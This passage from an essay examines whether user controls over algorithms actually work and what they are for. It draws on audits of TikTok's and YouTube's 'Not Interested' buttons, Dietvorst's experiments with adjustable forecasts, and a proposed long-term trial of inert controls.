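Both skipping videos and pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button reduced the number of unwanted videos. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), an article from the researchers' own university, reports that the button worked better than skipping in three of five runs each for cooking and fitness, and in four of five for betting. This comparison may slightly understate how well the button works, because the accounts that pressed it had watched the video first, which TikTok treats as a sign of interest.

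The effect often didn't last once accounts stopped pressing the button and started watching the topic again. Many soon had feeds full of it, though this was less common with betting. When someone goes back to watching cooking videos, TikTok could reasonably infer that they have changed their mind about cooking. But a person trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video because they find it hard to resist, while still wanting their earlier instruction to count for more. The audit can't show what would have happened if the accounts had stopped pressing the button without watching the topic again.

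Audits of YouTube disagree. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, which drew on 22,722 volunteers, concluded that YouTube's controls don't really work. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that in the study, the "dislike" button prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11%. According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that the report didn't take into account how its systems work.

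*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports that the "Not interested" button was the most effective way to clear a topic from the homepage, but that nothing significantly reduced the topic among the recommendations beside a video. Nearly half of the people surveyed didn't know about the button. Those who did thought it worked less well than "Don't recommend channel", although the paper's audit found the opposite. People can misjudge a control's effectiveness in either direction, so asking whether they feel in control is a poor way to measure whether they have it.

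### Acceptance and honesty

Dietvorst and colleagues admit that their participants often made the model's forecasts worse. They argue that organisations may have to accept this to reduce people's errors overall. Gaining acceptance is a legitimate aim if the model does better than the people who would otherwise ignore it. The researchers also warn that staff who have to use an imperfect model's forecasts unchanged may become dissatisfied or push for change.

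The participants knew how large a change they could make and had to type out the rule before they began, so they were not tricked. A person can reasonably prefer a small say to none, even if it makes little difference to the result.

But adjustability makes people more willing to accept any advice, good or bad. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as much as it did for the model's (46% to 69%). A vendor could presumably use the same feature to get people to accept a tool that performs worse than they do. H − M would then be negative, and every extra user would make the average decision worse.

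Token control can also shift blame. If a bank lets its loan officers adjust a score by two points, it may later claim that the officers made the decision, although two points would rarely have changed the outcome. The officers may believe this too. In the drone experiment, people who could choose between two useless actions felt more responsible for the crash than people who had only one action available.

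Piotr Sapiezynski, a researcher on the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and violates the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded to the outlet's questions when the article appeared. The accusation depends on what TikTok promises the button will do. TikTok describes it as a way to let the algorithm know that the user no longer wants to see certain content. That is weaker than a promise to remove the content, but many users probably understand it as one.

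A small control doesn't mislead people if the interface shows what it changes, by how much and for how long. A slider labeled "adjust by up to 2 percentiles" does this. TikTok's button would come closer if its label were "show fewer videos like this until you watch one again", though fewer people might then press it. A physician who removes a bright area from the total in Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity also needs to know that the change won't reach the image archive, or they may think they have corrected the patient's record.

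### Trials with disconnected controls

None of the forecasting experiments described here can show whether people keep accepting a control after they have had time to learn how little it does. Participants in the bicycle study spent about 21 minutes on it, and those in the Swiss study never learned how accurate their predictions were. A better test would run for months and compare working controls with ones that have no effect.

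Retail chains would be a good place to start, because their planners forecast sales every day, soon learn the true figures and can usually tolerate a few errors. The inert control would have to be one whose effects are hard to see, such as a menu for choosing which facts the model should weight more heavily, because planners would immediately notice if a slider for the forecast itself didn't change the number. One group of planners would get a working menu, another an inert one, and a third no menu. Planners would have to agree beforehand that some menus might be disconnected, and the researchers would tell them afterwards which ones were. This warning might make them more suspicious than usual, but testing inert controls secretly would be hard to justify.

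If the planners with the inert menu were still using the model as often as the others after six months, and were just as satisfied, the feeling of control would be enough to explain acceptance. If they gradually stopped using it while the others continued, acceptance would evidently depend on the control being real. The trial would need about 350 planners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% use, and more if planners in the same shop influence each other.

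An employer can find out much sooner whether its staff's adjustments help. The software only has to save both the original and adjusted forecasts so that someone can compare them with actual sales. After a few hundred forecasts, the employer would have a reasonable estimate of c for the whole team. Identifying individual planners who reliably improve the forecasts would take longer, but those planners should then have a wider limit than their colleagues.
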